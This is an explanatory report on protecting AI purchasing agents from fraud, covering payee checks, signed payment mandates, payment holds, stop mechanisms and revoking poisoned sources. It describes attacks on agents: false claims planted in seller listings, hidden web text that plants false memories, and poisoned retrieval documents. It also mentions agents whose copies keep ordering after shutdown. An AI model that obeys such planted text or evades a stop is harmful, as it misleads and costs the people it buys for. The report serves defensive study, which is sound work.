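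In *CryptoBench* (2025), accuracy generally fell when models worked inside an agent framework, whereas in CAIA, tools raised accuracy for nearly every model. *TraderBench* (2026) adds direct manipulation by changing market conditions in stages from normal to hostile. That makes it a better test of resistance to false data, but it measures trading, not whether an agent verifies a payee.

### Asking the bank whose account it is

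Many banks already check one of the most important facts, whether an account belongs to the named payee. The service is called Confirmation of Payee in Britain and Verification of Payee in the euro area, where banks have had to offer it since October 2025. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether they match. The result comes back before the payment goes out: a match, a close match, no match, or no check possible.

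Estimates of the effect vary widely. SurePay, the company behind the Dutch version, credits it with cutting fraud by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%. But SurePay sells the service, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Britain's largest banks introduced the check in 2020, but the trade body UK Finance reports that losses to scams in which victims authorise a transfer themselves rose from £455.8 million in 2019 to £583.2 million in 2021. The check may still have helped, since online fraud grew during the pandemic, but the losses show that many scams work without a mismatched name or succeed because the victim ignores the warning.

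The purchasing software can block every payment for which the bank's name check returns "no match", but it has to take the name from the company register. If it copies the name from the fraudster's invoice, the bank may confirm that the account is in that name. The check also covers only bank transfers, so for card payments the laboratory has to rely on other evidence, such as the seller's merchant ID.

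### Taking the middle price

Blockchain lending services need current prices but can't look them up on the web, so programs called oracles supply them. Many oracles collect prices from several reporters and use the median, the middle value when the prices are in order. If fewer than half of the reporters submit false prices, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest prices, whereas a single false price can move an average by any amount.

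The laboratory's agent can use the same method. Suppose that dealers quote $4,000, $5,200, $5,400, $5,500 and $5,900 for the centrifuge. The median is $5,400, and it would stay there even if the lowest quote fell to $1. The unfamiliar site's quote of $4,000 is 26% below the median, which is a reason to use a higher p for that seller but isn't proof of fraud.

Taking the median can fail to protect against manipulation when reporters share a source. In June 2024 an attacker took about $19 million from UwU Lend, a cryptocurrency lending service. According to the security firm SlowMist, UwU Lend priced a dollar-linked coin at the median of 11 readings, most of which came from the same five trading pools. The attacker moved five of the readings by making large trades in those pools with borrowed money.

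Five of 11 is a minority, so the median stayed within the range of the other six prices. The attacker only needed to move it from one end of that range to the other, borrowing the coin at about $0.99 and profiting when the service valued it at about $1.03. An operator should check that price sources are independent before counting them, and treat a wide spread among unmanipulated prices as a weakness in itself.

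### What a signed payment proves

Agent payment protocols set rules for how an agent, a seller and a payment provider exchange requests and proofs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records that reveal any later change. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes three mandates.

1. The user signs an intent mandate, such as a request for a particular centrifuge.
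2. The agent assembles an order, and the seller signs a cart mandate listing the goods and prices.
3. The user's wallet signs a payment mandate that authorises a particular payment method for that cart.

Version 0.2 of the protocol also has open and closed mandates. An open mandate can set limits in advance, such as a maximum amount, and software checks the closed mandate for the actual purchase against those limits. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that closed mandates contain a fingerprint of the seller-signed checkout, so nobody can reuse a payment mandate for a different order.

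These signatures prove that the user authorised the payment and that nobody has altered the order since. They are useful in a dispute, and they stop an attacker from changing the amount on the way to the bank. They don't prove that the seller is honest or that the centrifuge exists. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) also notes that AP2 doesn't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy.

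Louck and colleagues tested this gap by putting false claims in a seller's product description. For example, a description said that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. Across 90 scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the more expensive product 73.3% of the time, GPT-5.5 41.1% and Claude Opus 5 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 sometimes checked availability with the seller or suggested a third product. In every successful attack, the order matched the listing, so all the signatures were valid.

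Google's consumer assistant responded very differently to the same claim depending on how the text arrived. It rejected the most effective claim in all eight trials when the experimenters pasted the text into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it fetched that claim from a web page.

Limits in the mandate can stop some attacks. Louck and colleagues applied two of AP2's limits to the results of attacks on 27 models. A list of permitted payees blocked all 634 payments redirected to an attacker, and a maximum set at the requested price blocked all 534 inflated prices. The maximum stopped none of the 597 unwanted add-ons, because they left the total unchanged. Operators have to set these limits themselves, since AP2's sample agent for user-confirmed purchases leaves them empty. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) adds that the specification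 doesn't enforce limits on payees.

Louck and colleagues propose two further checks. One compares the order with the listing the agent saw, which catches add-ons and changed prices. The other asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. In one test, this second check flagged all 68 orders that the false stock claims had produced. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product where the user had set no budget, but none of the eight with a budget. However, if the user has set a budget and the attacker's product costs less than the limit, the user isn't asked to confirm that purchase either.

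Other protocols concentrate on moving the money. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes x402, in which a website answers an agent's request with a price and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. It rates the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments network Tempo, as the most mature of the protocols it reviewed as of early 2026. It also cites an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in deals between agents on one platform, made without verification or escrow, in which a third party holds the money until delivery.

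The order for the $4,000 centrifuge could pass every check in AP2. The manager asked for a centrifuge, the site listed one at that price, and the order matches the listing. The confirmation rule would not be triggered either, because the fraudulent offer is the cheapest. A list of permitted payees would block the payment unless someone had added the seller without first checking who it was.

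## Holding and halting pending actions

A fraudulent order that passes every check can still fail if the money hasn't left the laboratory's account. A hold is a set delay between an agent's decision and the action, during which someone can cancel the action. In that time the manufacturer may return a call, or another buyer may report the site.

### From decision to payment

An agent normally pays by calling a tool that sends the money at once. To create a hold, the operator puts a separate payment program between the agent and the tool. For the centrifuge, it works like this:

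1. **Prepare.** The agent fills in the order, and the program puts it in an outbox instead of sending it.
2. **Record.** The program stores the payee, the amount, the sources the agent relied on and a unique order number. If the program has to retry, the bank can use the number to recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice.
3. **Wait.** The program tells the agent that the order is in the queue, not that it has gone through, and notifies the manager. The agent can get on with other work.
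4. **Check again.** When the time is up, the program repeats the quick checks, such as blocklists and the name on the payee's account, and confirms that the manager still wants the machine.
5. **Execute.** If nothing has changed and nobody has cancelled, the program pays and records the result.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds pending actions for agents that use many tools. The system keeps outgoing messages in an outbox and edits files in a private copy. Before it releases anything, it examines the whole task, because steps that look harmless separately can do harm together. In one example, an agent reads an error log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares to post the summary in a chat channel.

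In a test on 45 risky tasks, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 of the actions and detected five more only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The comparison probably overstates Cordon's advantage, because Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of harm it checks for and used imitations of the rival defences. The tasks involved leaked secrets, unsafe changes to files and mass deletions, but no dishonest sellers. An order placed with such a seller might not break any rule that Cordon could check.

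*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar outbox on emails. The outbox held back all 500 invalid emails and released all 500 valid ones. Because the operator has to supply the test of what counts as valid, this result shows that an outbox can reliably hold an action, but not that it can recognise a fraud.

### Which actions to hold

Most agent actions do not need to be held. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an operator can always delete from an agent's context anything the agent has read, but can only partly undo what it has changed in the outside world. Actions that change something fall into three classes.

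| Class | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Saving a draft order | Act at once and record how to undo it |
| Reversible at a cost | Booking an installer who charges $100 for a cancellation | Hold if the expected cost of cancelling exceeds the cost of waiting |
| Irreversible | Transferring $4,000 to a new seller, or sending card details | Hold, unless the possible loss is very small |

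Undoing an action often means taking a second action to offset it, such as cancelling a booking. *POLAR* (2026) traces this method, called compensation, to the Saga pattern, a 1987 database design. Compensation can't recall an email that someone has already read.

Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on who would have to undo it. A fraudulent shop won't honour its promise of a refund, so the operator should treat a payment as reversible only if someone independent of the seller, such as the card issuer, can return the money.

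Bank transfers are hard to reverse. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that when fraudsters tricked people into making transfers, British banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. Banks have to reimburse many of these victims anyway, but the rule covers only individuals, very small firms and some charities, so a university would probably bear the loss itself.

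A program can also hold an action based on the evidence behind it. In *MemTX* (2026), the software blocks an irreversible action while a belief it may depend on is still tentative. For example, an agent can't issue a refund until it has settled whether the customer is eligible. Reversible actions go ahead without this check.

### How long to wait

The best length depends on how quickly people expose bad sources. Suppose, for illustration, that half of them come to light within 12 hours of the order, and half of the remainder in each further 12 hours. A hold of *t* hours then catches:

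share caught = 1 − 0.5^(*t* ÷ 12)

A 24-hour hold catches 75% and a 48-hour hold catches 94%, so the second day adds much less than the first but costs as much. Suppose also that the $4,000 order still has a 1% chance of being fraudulent after the earlier checks, and that each hour without the machine costs the laboratory $0.50.

| Hold | Share caught | Expected fraud loss | Cost of delay | Total |
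|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $40.00 | $0 | $40.00 |
| 12 hours | 50% | $20.00 | $6 | $26.00 |
| 24 hours | 75% | $10.00 | $12 | $22.00 |
| 48 hours | 94% | $2.50 | $24 | $26.50 |
| 72 hours | 98% | $0.63 | $36 | $36.63 |

The total is lowest when one more hour of waiting costs exactly as much as it saves:

best length = *h* × log₂(*p* × *L* × ln 2 ÷ (*h* × *c*))

Here *h* is the time in which half of bad sources are discovered, *p* is the chance of fraud, *L* is the loss and *c* is the hourly cost of delay. With these numbers, the best hold lasts about 26 hours. If delay cost more than about $2.30 an hour, no hold would be worthwhile.

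For a small shop, 12 hours is very optimistic. If half of bad shops took 60 days to be discovered, in line with Mashood and Nabeel's median for malicious domains, a 24-hour hold would catch only about 1% of them. Some victims are also slow to realise they have been defrauded. UK Finance reports that romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they recognise the fraud, and Frontier Economics cites evidence that investment scams may take 18 months on average to be reported.

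Like a quarantine, a hold is useless if nobody looks for problems during it, so the laboratory has to use the time to call the manufacturer or have the manager read the order. A 48-hour hold that starts on Friday evening will end before the manager is back at work, so the program should count only working hours for orders that a person has to review.

### Making a stop work

Shutting down the agent may not stop the payment. The order may be in a queue on another computer, or the agent may have started copies of itself that are placing the same order. The laboratory should therefore place the stop in the payment program, which every copy has to use, and apply it to the order or the seller rather than to a particular agent. A stop on a seller also has to block new orders, or another copy could submit one. The laboratory needs good records to find every pending action that relies on a bad source,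 and it also needs them when it revokes the source.

The stop also has to work when a poisoned source has misled the agent. A message to halt isn't enough, because the agent may keep acting on the false page. Only the payment program should have the card number and bank credentials, so that the agent can't pay any other way.

A manager can also cancel an order just after the program has read its status as pending, and the program may then pay based on the old status. To prevent this race condition, the database should change the status from "pending" to "released" in a single step that fails if the order is no longer pending, and the program should pay only after that step succeeds. Cancellation works the same way, so an order can't be both released and cancelled. If the release came first, the manager sees at once that it is too late to cancel and can call the bank. If the program can't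 reach the database, it shouldn't pay.

An agent may be stopped partway through a task, for example after it has booked an installer for the centrifuge. Atomix undoes completed steps in reverse order and reports any that it can't undo. A crash is harder to handle because it may be unclear whether the bank received the last request. Cordon resends such a request only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it marks the case for someone to investigate.

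Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery by giving each tool call a 30% chance of failing during 30 retail customer-service tasks. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 0% to 7% for most alternatives. A simpler method that restores a saved checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, but it can't hold back an irreversible email.

### Who may stop an order

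Anyone in the laboratory should be able to pause a single order, since a mistaken pause usually does little harm. Only someone who has looked into the reason for the pause should be able to resume the order. Stopping every agent at once is much more disruptive, so the operator might limit that power to a few people and require a second person to confirm the stop within a few hours.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let it run without approval more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction, so these figures don't show that users caught dangerous actions.

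As with new shops, most automatic alerts will be false because fraud is rare. UK Finance calculated from 2021 data that 1 in 10,188 Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant bank transfers, was a scam of this kind. Across a wider group of payment systems, the figure was 1 in 28,940. The British government later estimated that about 0.12% of payments would raise a fraud alert. These figures imply roughly 12 to 35 alerts for every scam, even if the alerts catch every one. An alert should therefore pause the order and show the reason, but leave the decision to a person.

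An attacker can also trigger alarms on purpose. A rival dealer might report an honest seller as a fraud, or plant a page that does so, to make the laboratory buy elsewhere. An outside complaint should prompt a review but not cancel an order by itself. The program should record who complained, so that staff can give less weight to people who repeatedly raise false alarms. If nobody reviews a paused payment in time, the program should refuse it. An honest dealer could then lose a sale because of a malicious complaint, but if the program paid automatically, a fraudster could get paid by keeping the staff too busy to review the payment.

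### What banks' delays have achieved

British banks must normally complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) has let them delay suspicious payments by up to three more business days. The press calls this the 72-hour rule, but the delay can be longer if it spans a weekend.

An operator could copy several of the rule's safeguards. By the end of the next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or another relevant party, and only for as long as it needs to. It must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and what the payer has to do, unless doing so would be unlawful. The bank must cover any charges or interest that the delay causes, whether or not the payment goes through.

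The government forecast a net benefit of £87.7 million, almost all of it from banks having fewer victims to reimburse. The forecast left out most of the banks' costs of using the power because there was no reliable data on them. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an official review of the forecast, accepted the figures after corrections but rated the plan for monitoring the rule's effects as weak.

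This weakness makes the results hard to judge. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023. But it was evaluating a requirement to reimburse victims that began in October 2024, and didn't measure the effect of the delay power separately. One firm reported losses about 50% below its forecast, but it had introduced holds for risky payments along with new detection software and warnings, so the holds may have helped by an unknown amount.

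The harm from false alarms is just as uncertain. Banks told Frontier Economics that they were pausing and freezing more payments, but they didn't supply comparable data on how many they held or how many of those were legitimate. Britain's financial ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays. The greatest concern was about businesses, because a delayed payment can disrupt wages or supplies. Before the rule took effect, Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* quoted a payments executive who expected the rule's unintended consequences to hurt consumers most.

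A bank could instead delay a whole class of payments, whether or not they look suspicious. GASA's *APP Scams and Fraud*, an opinion piece, proposes a 24-hour delay on high-value first payments to a new payee, arguing that people seldom need these to be instant. This would suit a purchasing agent better than the British rule, because a convincing false page may not raise suspicion, but it would also delay many more honest payments.

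Part of the reason for delaying people's payments doesn't apply to agents. *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, research for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, discusses slowing transactions to give people time to think. A person rushed by a fraudster may reconsider after a night's sleep, but an agent that rereads the same pages a day later will probably reach the same conclusion. It needs new evidence or a person's judgement.

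### Time delays on blockchains

Many blockchain services use a program called a timelock to delay changes to their rules. Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, has published timelock code with a minimum delay of two days. An administrator queues a change, which everyone can inspect. The administrator can cancel the change during the delay or execute it within 14 days after the delay ends, before it expires.

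The delay has to come between approval and execution. Beanstalk, another cryptocurrency service, made emergency proposals wait a day before execution. In April 2022 an attacker published a malicious proposal and waited out the day. They then borrowed enough money to control the vote, approved the proposal and executed it in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. The proposal had been public throughout the delay, but nobody stopped it, and there was no time to react after the vote.

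Delays can also hold up repairs. In September 2021, an error in an update caused Compound to start paying out tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens, and the fix had to go through a governance process that took about a week. An operator should therefore allow stops to take effect immediately and delay only new payments and rule changes.

### Paying only after delivery

Escrow holds the laboratory's payment until the goods arrive and refunds it if they never do. This extends the time for discovering a fraud from a day or two to the whole delivery period, which helps when a fraudulent shop is not exposed quickly.

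Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, propose an escrow system for agents that buy services from one another. The buyer's money goes into a program on a blockchain. The agent doing the work collects cryptographic proof of its actions, such as a record of what a website returned. The escrow program releases the money if the proof is valid and refunds the buyer if the check fails or time runs out. Three tiers match the effort to the stakes:

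- Below $10, the system accepts a simple receipt and settles many payments together.
- From $10 to $1,000, each payment has its own escrow and needs full proof.
- Above $1,000, the system requires additional witnesses and may add several signatures or a challenge period, during which someone can object before the payment becomes final.

The $4,000 centrifuge would fall into the highest tier, but the proof might still be too weak. Goenka and colleagues give an order receipt as an example of proof in online shopping, but a fraudulent shop can issue a genuine receipt for a machine that doesn't exist. For physical goods, the escrow should hold the payment until the carrier has recorded the delivery and someone at the laboratory has opened the box. Goenka and colleagues assessed TessPay by reasoning through attacks such as fake deposits and stolen keys, so its performance with real buyers remains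 unknown.

Somebody also has to decide whether the seller has delivered. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for trade between agents, a separate evaluator agent can do this. Mao and colleagues warn that the evaluator gives attackers a new target. If it relies on the seller's documents, a fraudster can mislead it just as they can mislead the buyer's agent. As with any other outside check, the laboratory has to choose the escrow service itself.

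### The cost in speed

People use agents partly because they are fast, and a 24-hour hold can last far longer than the task. The usual reply is that few actions need a hold. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the task.

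The share of tasks that need a hold may be much higher than the share of calls that do. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks with 50 calls would include at least one irreversible call. For a purchasing agent, the share is higher still, because almost every successful task ends in a payment.

Even so, a hold loses only part of the time the agent saves. The agent can still search, compare offers and prepare the order in minutes, then start another task while it waits. A day's delay matters little for a centrifuge that takes weeks to arrive. The laboratory can reduce delays further by holding only large first payments to new sellers and any payment made after a seller's bank details change. Routine orders with established dealers can go through at once.

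Holds don't suit purchases whose price really changes within minutes, such as currency trades. For these, the operator has to rely on strict spending limits and approved sellers. A countdown on a shop's page doesn't justify shortening the hold, because a fraudster can add a countdown to any offer.

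## Revoking a source and repairing what it touched

A hold protects one payment for a day or two, but the laboratory may not discover that a source is bad until weeks after an agent first read it. By then the agent may have stored the source's claims in memory, repeated them to colleagues and used them to prepare other orders. Revocation has to deal with these effects as well as block the source. Blocking takes one entry in a list, but finding everything derived from the source is much harder and depends on records that the software has to keep from the start.

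### From first suspicion to reinstatement

1. **Detect.** The first sign may be a missing delivery, a new blocklist entry or a colleague who reports a wrong answer. The software pauses every payment that depends on the source.
2. **Confirm.** A person checks the evidence and decides how much to revoke. If a stranger planted one comment on a good forum, the laboratory should revoke that comment or account, not the whole forum.
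3. **Block new reads.** The software refuses the source to every agent, including through redirects and cached copies.
4. **Cancel dependent actions.** The payment program cancels pending orders, and staff call the bank about any that have already gone out.
5. **Delete or mark stored copies.** Marking keeps the evidence and allows a mistake to be reversed, but it works only if the software hides marked items from the agent.
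6. **Recompute answers.** The agent works out affected answers again from the sources that remain.
7. **Tell those affected.** Anyone who received a wrong answer gets a correction, because they may have acted on it or passed it on.
8. **Decide on reinstatement.** If the source was innocent or has fixed the problem, a reviewer can restore its permissions, starting with permission to read.

Blocking has to come before repair. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first withdraws everything derived from a bad item, then rebuilds what it can and returns only what passes a check. Without the initial withdrawal, the process took about half as long, but agents could use all the bad items until it finished.

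### One bad page and six items

In this invented example, the bad page is the dealer's product page for the $4,000 centrifuge, which includes customer reviews that the dealer wrote. The agent has based three stored facts, two answers and one pending order on that page.

| Item | What it rests on | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1: the dealer ships reliably | The page | Withdraw |
| Fact 2: the dealer sells the machine for $4,000 | The page | Withdraw |
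| Fact 3: the manufacturer's warranty lasts two years | The page, or the manufacturer's manual | Keep, citing only the manual |
| Answer 1: the manager should buy from this dealer | Facts 1 and 2 | Withdraw and tell the manager |
| Answer 2: the machine's median price is $5,400 | Fact 2 and four other quotations | Recompute: the median is now $5,450 |
| Pending order | Answer 1 | Cancel |

Fact 3 stays because the manual supports it without the page. The software still has to check that the manual and the page are independent sources. If the agent downloaded the manual from the dealer's site, fact 3 has no independent support and has to be removed too.

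A provenance record is a log of which source each stored fact, answer or action rests on. To find all six items, it has to hold:

- the exact address and account that the agent read, and when
- a saved copy of the text, since the dealer may change or remove the page
- every earlier item that went into the new one, including notes from memory
- whether the item needs all of its inputs, as answer 1 does, or could stand on any one of them, as fact 3 could
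- who received each answer, and which orders relied on it.

Existing records may not be detailed enough to trace a fact to the web page it came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory system that stores each item with the agent that wrote it, the protocol it came through, a trust score and a history of changes. An operator can use these fields to isolate everything that one agent wrote, but none of them identifies the source web page.

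Even a few missing links can leave many affected items in use, because each missing link also hides whatever the agent derived further along the chain. With complete links, the system built by Zhao and colleagues left none of the affected items in use, which its design guarantees. When they deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did. Summaries are a common cause of missing links. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that condensing notes into a summary may destroy the links needed for a later clean-up. The software should therefore store a list of inputs with every summary.

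Some of the items left behind may be harmless, though. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) distinguishes between items that descend from a corrected fact and items that the correction makes wrong. Following links drawn by a language model missed 44% to 45% of all descendants but still repaired 97% to 100% of the wrong items. This method is useful when an honest supplier corrects one price. After a fraud, the laboratory should withdraw every descendant first, since nobody yet knows which of the dealer's statements were false.

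After a deletion, Zhao and colleagues' system rebuilt only 22.4% of the repairable items in a test on tool use and 5.1% in a test on long-term memory. Trying to repair everything would have raised those figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many items needed the deleted source and had nothing to replace it. Checks on rebuilt items also have to be strict, since a check of format alone passed 88.6% of outdated items.

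### Tracing a wrong answer to its document

If the provenance record is incomplete, the laboratory may have to work backwards from a wrong answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a tool for this, RAGForensics, in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A user reports a question and its wrong answer. The tool retrieves the five documents that best match the question and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the documents that do, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until it has five that do not.

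Across three attacks and three sets of questions, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of documents correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the rest. The tool can also help test whether an attack caused a wrong answer. If the system gives the same answer after the suspect documents are removed, the error probably came from the model.

A later paper by several of the same researchers, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On two sets of questions, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the planted documents because instructions inside them misled the model that judged them.

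Their own tool, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It takes the documents in order of similarity to the question, five at a time, and checks whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer. It stops once half of the batches don't. It then gives each document in those batches a score that averages three measures:

- how similar the document is to the question
- how well a small language model can predict the question from the document
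- how likely the document makes the wrong answer.

Finally, RAGOrigin splits the documents into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring ones as planted. In nine attacks, it missed almost no planted documents and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the others. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. But the split always produces a high-scoring group, so an operator needs separate evidence that an attack took place. For a false recommendation, the laboratory's main concern, the two tools did about equally well.

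Both tools need somebody to notice the wrong answer first. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which runs before the system answers. It calculates which words in each retrieved document most influence the model's output, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several documents. With balanced settings, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. On 17 questions where at least three honest documents supported the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%.

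If 1% of 10,000 questions were under attack, TRACE would catch 88 of the 100 attacks and raise about 1,300 false alarms, roughly 15 for each attack caught. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screen. TRACE also needs access to the model's internals, so an operator can't use it on a model that is available only through a company's service.

All three methods measure influence, and an influential document may be honest. In the rumour experiments by Hu and colleagues, true posts together suggested something false. The post with the strongest effect on its own was true, but removing it weakened the false belief more than removing a random post. In such a case the laboratory should withdraw the conclusion and keep the sources.

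### Memory keeps the claim after the block

Once an agent has stored a page's claim, it can repeat the claim without revisiting the page. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a constructed scenario that Forcepoint, a security company, used to illustrate this in August 2026. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the company, and it would have done so even if the travel page had been blocked in the meantime.

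In controlled tests, MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries to an agent, got false records into the agent's memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time on three small or older models. TechRadar cites a later paper that calls the test conditions idealised, so the rates may be lower in real use.

Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, whether a user confirmed it, and a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" would raise the score, and a memory that contradicts an existing one would wait for the user's confirmation. The recorded source is probably the most useful of these. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean a poisoned memory, and deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 on its measure of recovery. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing,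 because a plausible lie contains nothing suspicious. No automatic method could separate a planted instruction from a true fact in the same memory without destroying the fact, so these mixed memories were passed to a person.

A source label is useful only if it stays attached when the agent rewrites a memory. Otherwise, a claim from an unknown shop can end up recorded as the laboratory's own note. Louck's TMA-NM, which Bara also cites, ties a memory's authority to its origin and keeps that link when the agent rewrites the memory.

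Deleting bad memories may not correct the answer. In one case from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent had stored the wrong name for a button on a web page, and two later memories repeated it. A repair guided by a language model deleted all three but produced the same wrong name again. Wiping the whole memory also removed useful notes, which led to a different wrong answer. The successful repair deleted the same three memories, checked the page again and rebuilt them with the right name.

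*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes weakening suspicious memories gradually instead of deleting them. This suits uncertain cases, but bank account details confirmed to be false should stop influencing payments immediately. If the operator has also trained a model on the bad material, the model needs to be retrained separately, because cleaning the memory doesn't change the model.

### When nobody enforces the mark

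Many memory systems keep outdated facts but mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark has any effect. They gave five memory systems a cancelled policy, such as a rule that one reviewer could approve a software release, along with its replacement. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the cancelled one first every time, although one did so only after the experimenters turned off its default filter.

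The agents received the text without the mark. Across nine models, they followed the cancelled policy in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. An instruction to ignore outdated facts reduced the average only to 37.2%, since the agents couldn't tell which fact was outdated. The rate was zero when the software left out marked items before the agents read anything.

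These were real policies that an organisation had replaced, not planted lies. Most of the high rates came from cases where the prompt had no rule against the action. The same filter would still hide a revoked supplier page. The operator should also set the mark directly instead of telling the agent about the change in a message. When Shen and colleagues described the change in ordinary text, one system marked the old policy in four of nine cases, another in six, and the other three in none.

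### Web certificates and retracted papers

Browsers have faced the same problem for decades. A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right domain. If someone steals the site's secret key, the issuer revokes the certificate, and browsers have to find out. They can download a list of revoked certificates, which may be long and out of date, or ask the issuer about one certificate online, which slows the page down and reveals to the issuer which site the user is visiting.

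When an online revocation check gets no reply, browsers have usually loaded the page anyway, a policy called soft failure. This keeps the web working when an issuer's server breaks down, but an attacker who controls the user's connection can block the check. Yabing Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system in 2015 and found that many skipped the check and that mobile browsers never made it. The short list of revoked certificates built into Chrome covered only 0.35% of revocations.

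Certificate issuers and browser makers have since agreed to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029, so that a missed revocation matters for less time. Setting an expiry date on each approval of an agent's sources has the same effect. If the laboratory's software can't reach the revocation list, it should refuse to make payments rather than fail softly. For reading, that morning's copy of the list is probably good enough.

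Scientific journals have a different weakness, because they post retraction notices on their own sites while copies of the papers remain elsewhere. Jodi Schneider and colleagues studied citations of a clinical trial report that a journal had retracted for falsified data. In 2020 they reported that 107 of the 112 post-retraction citations they could examine didn't mention the retraction. AI systems also overlook retractions. MIT Technology Review described a test in 2025 in which researchers asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. It cited retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in only three.

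An agent can avoid much of this by checking a public retraction database whenever it uses a paper, including when it relies on an old note about it. The laboratory also needs to send its own corrections to each person and system that received the original answer.

### Mistaken revocation and shared blocklists

Revocation can also harm an honest source. In January 2009 a Google employee accidentally added a slash to the company's list of harmful sites. Every web address contains a slash, so for about 40 minutes Google warned users about practically every search result. Automatic repair can also fail, as it did in an early version of a filter built by Shen and colleagues. The filter inferred which of two conflicting policies was older from their order in the search results. On one system it hid the current policy and kept the cancelled one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to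 100%. The later version keeps both policies and reports the conflict when it can't tell which is older.

Sharing a blocklist exposes bad sources much faster. Suppose each laboratory dealing with a fraudulent shop has a 1% chance per day of exposing it. One laboratory would take 69 days to have an even chance of doing so, while 50 that shared their findings would take about a day and a half. But a mistaken entry would cut an honest dealer off from all 50, and a rival dealer could cause this by deceiving only one of them.

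Each entry should therefore name the reporter, include the evidence, cover the smallest possible part of a site and expire unless somebody renews it. A member can let a new entry suspend payments at once, but should look at the evidence before deleting anything. Entries copied from another list shouldn't count as further reports, because they add no independent evidence.

The dealer also needs a way to appeal. The laboratory should explain what it found, leaving out details that would help a fraudster avoid detection. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal by a fixed date. If the appeal succeeds, the laboratory should correct both its own list and the shared one. The agent can then use the marked facts again, but it should fetch current prices and stock levels first.

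### What to measure

A laboratory should measure time to revoke from when an agent first reads the bad source. If it measures from the first complaint, a laboratory that takes two months to notice a fraud and an hour to block it will appear to have responded quickly. Recording separate times for noticing the problem, blocking the source and withdrawing the last dependent item is more useful. The number of payments made in that time shows how much the delay mattered.

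The share of dependent items that the revocation procedure finds is harder to measure, because an item with a missing link doesn't appear in the provenance record. The operator can test this by publishing a harmless page with an invented catalogue number and letting agents use it for a month. The operator then revokes the page and searches every memory, summary and answer for the number. If the search finds 40 items and the revocation procedure found 34 of them, the share is 85%. The true share may be lower, because an agent can pass on a claim from the page without repeating the number.

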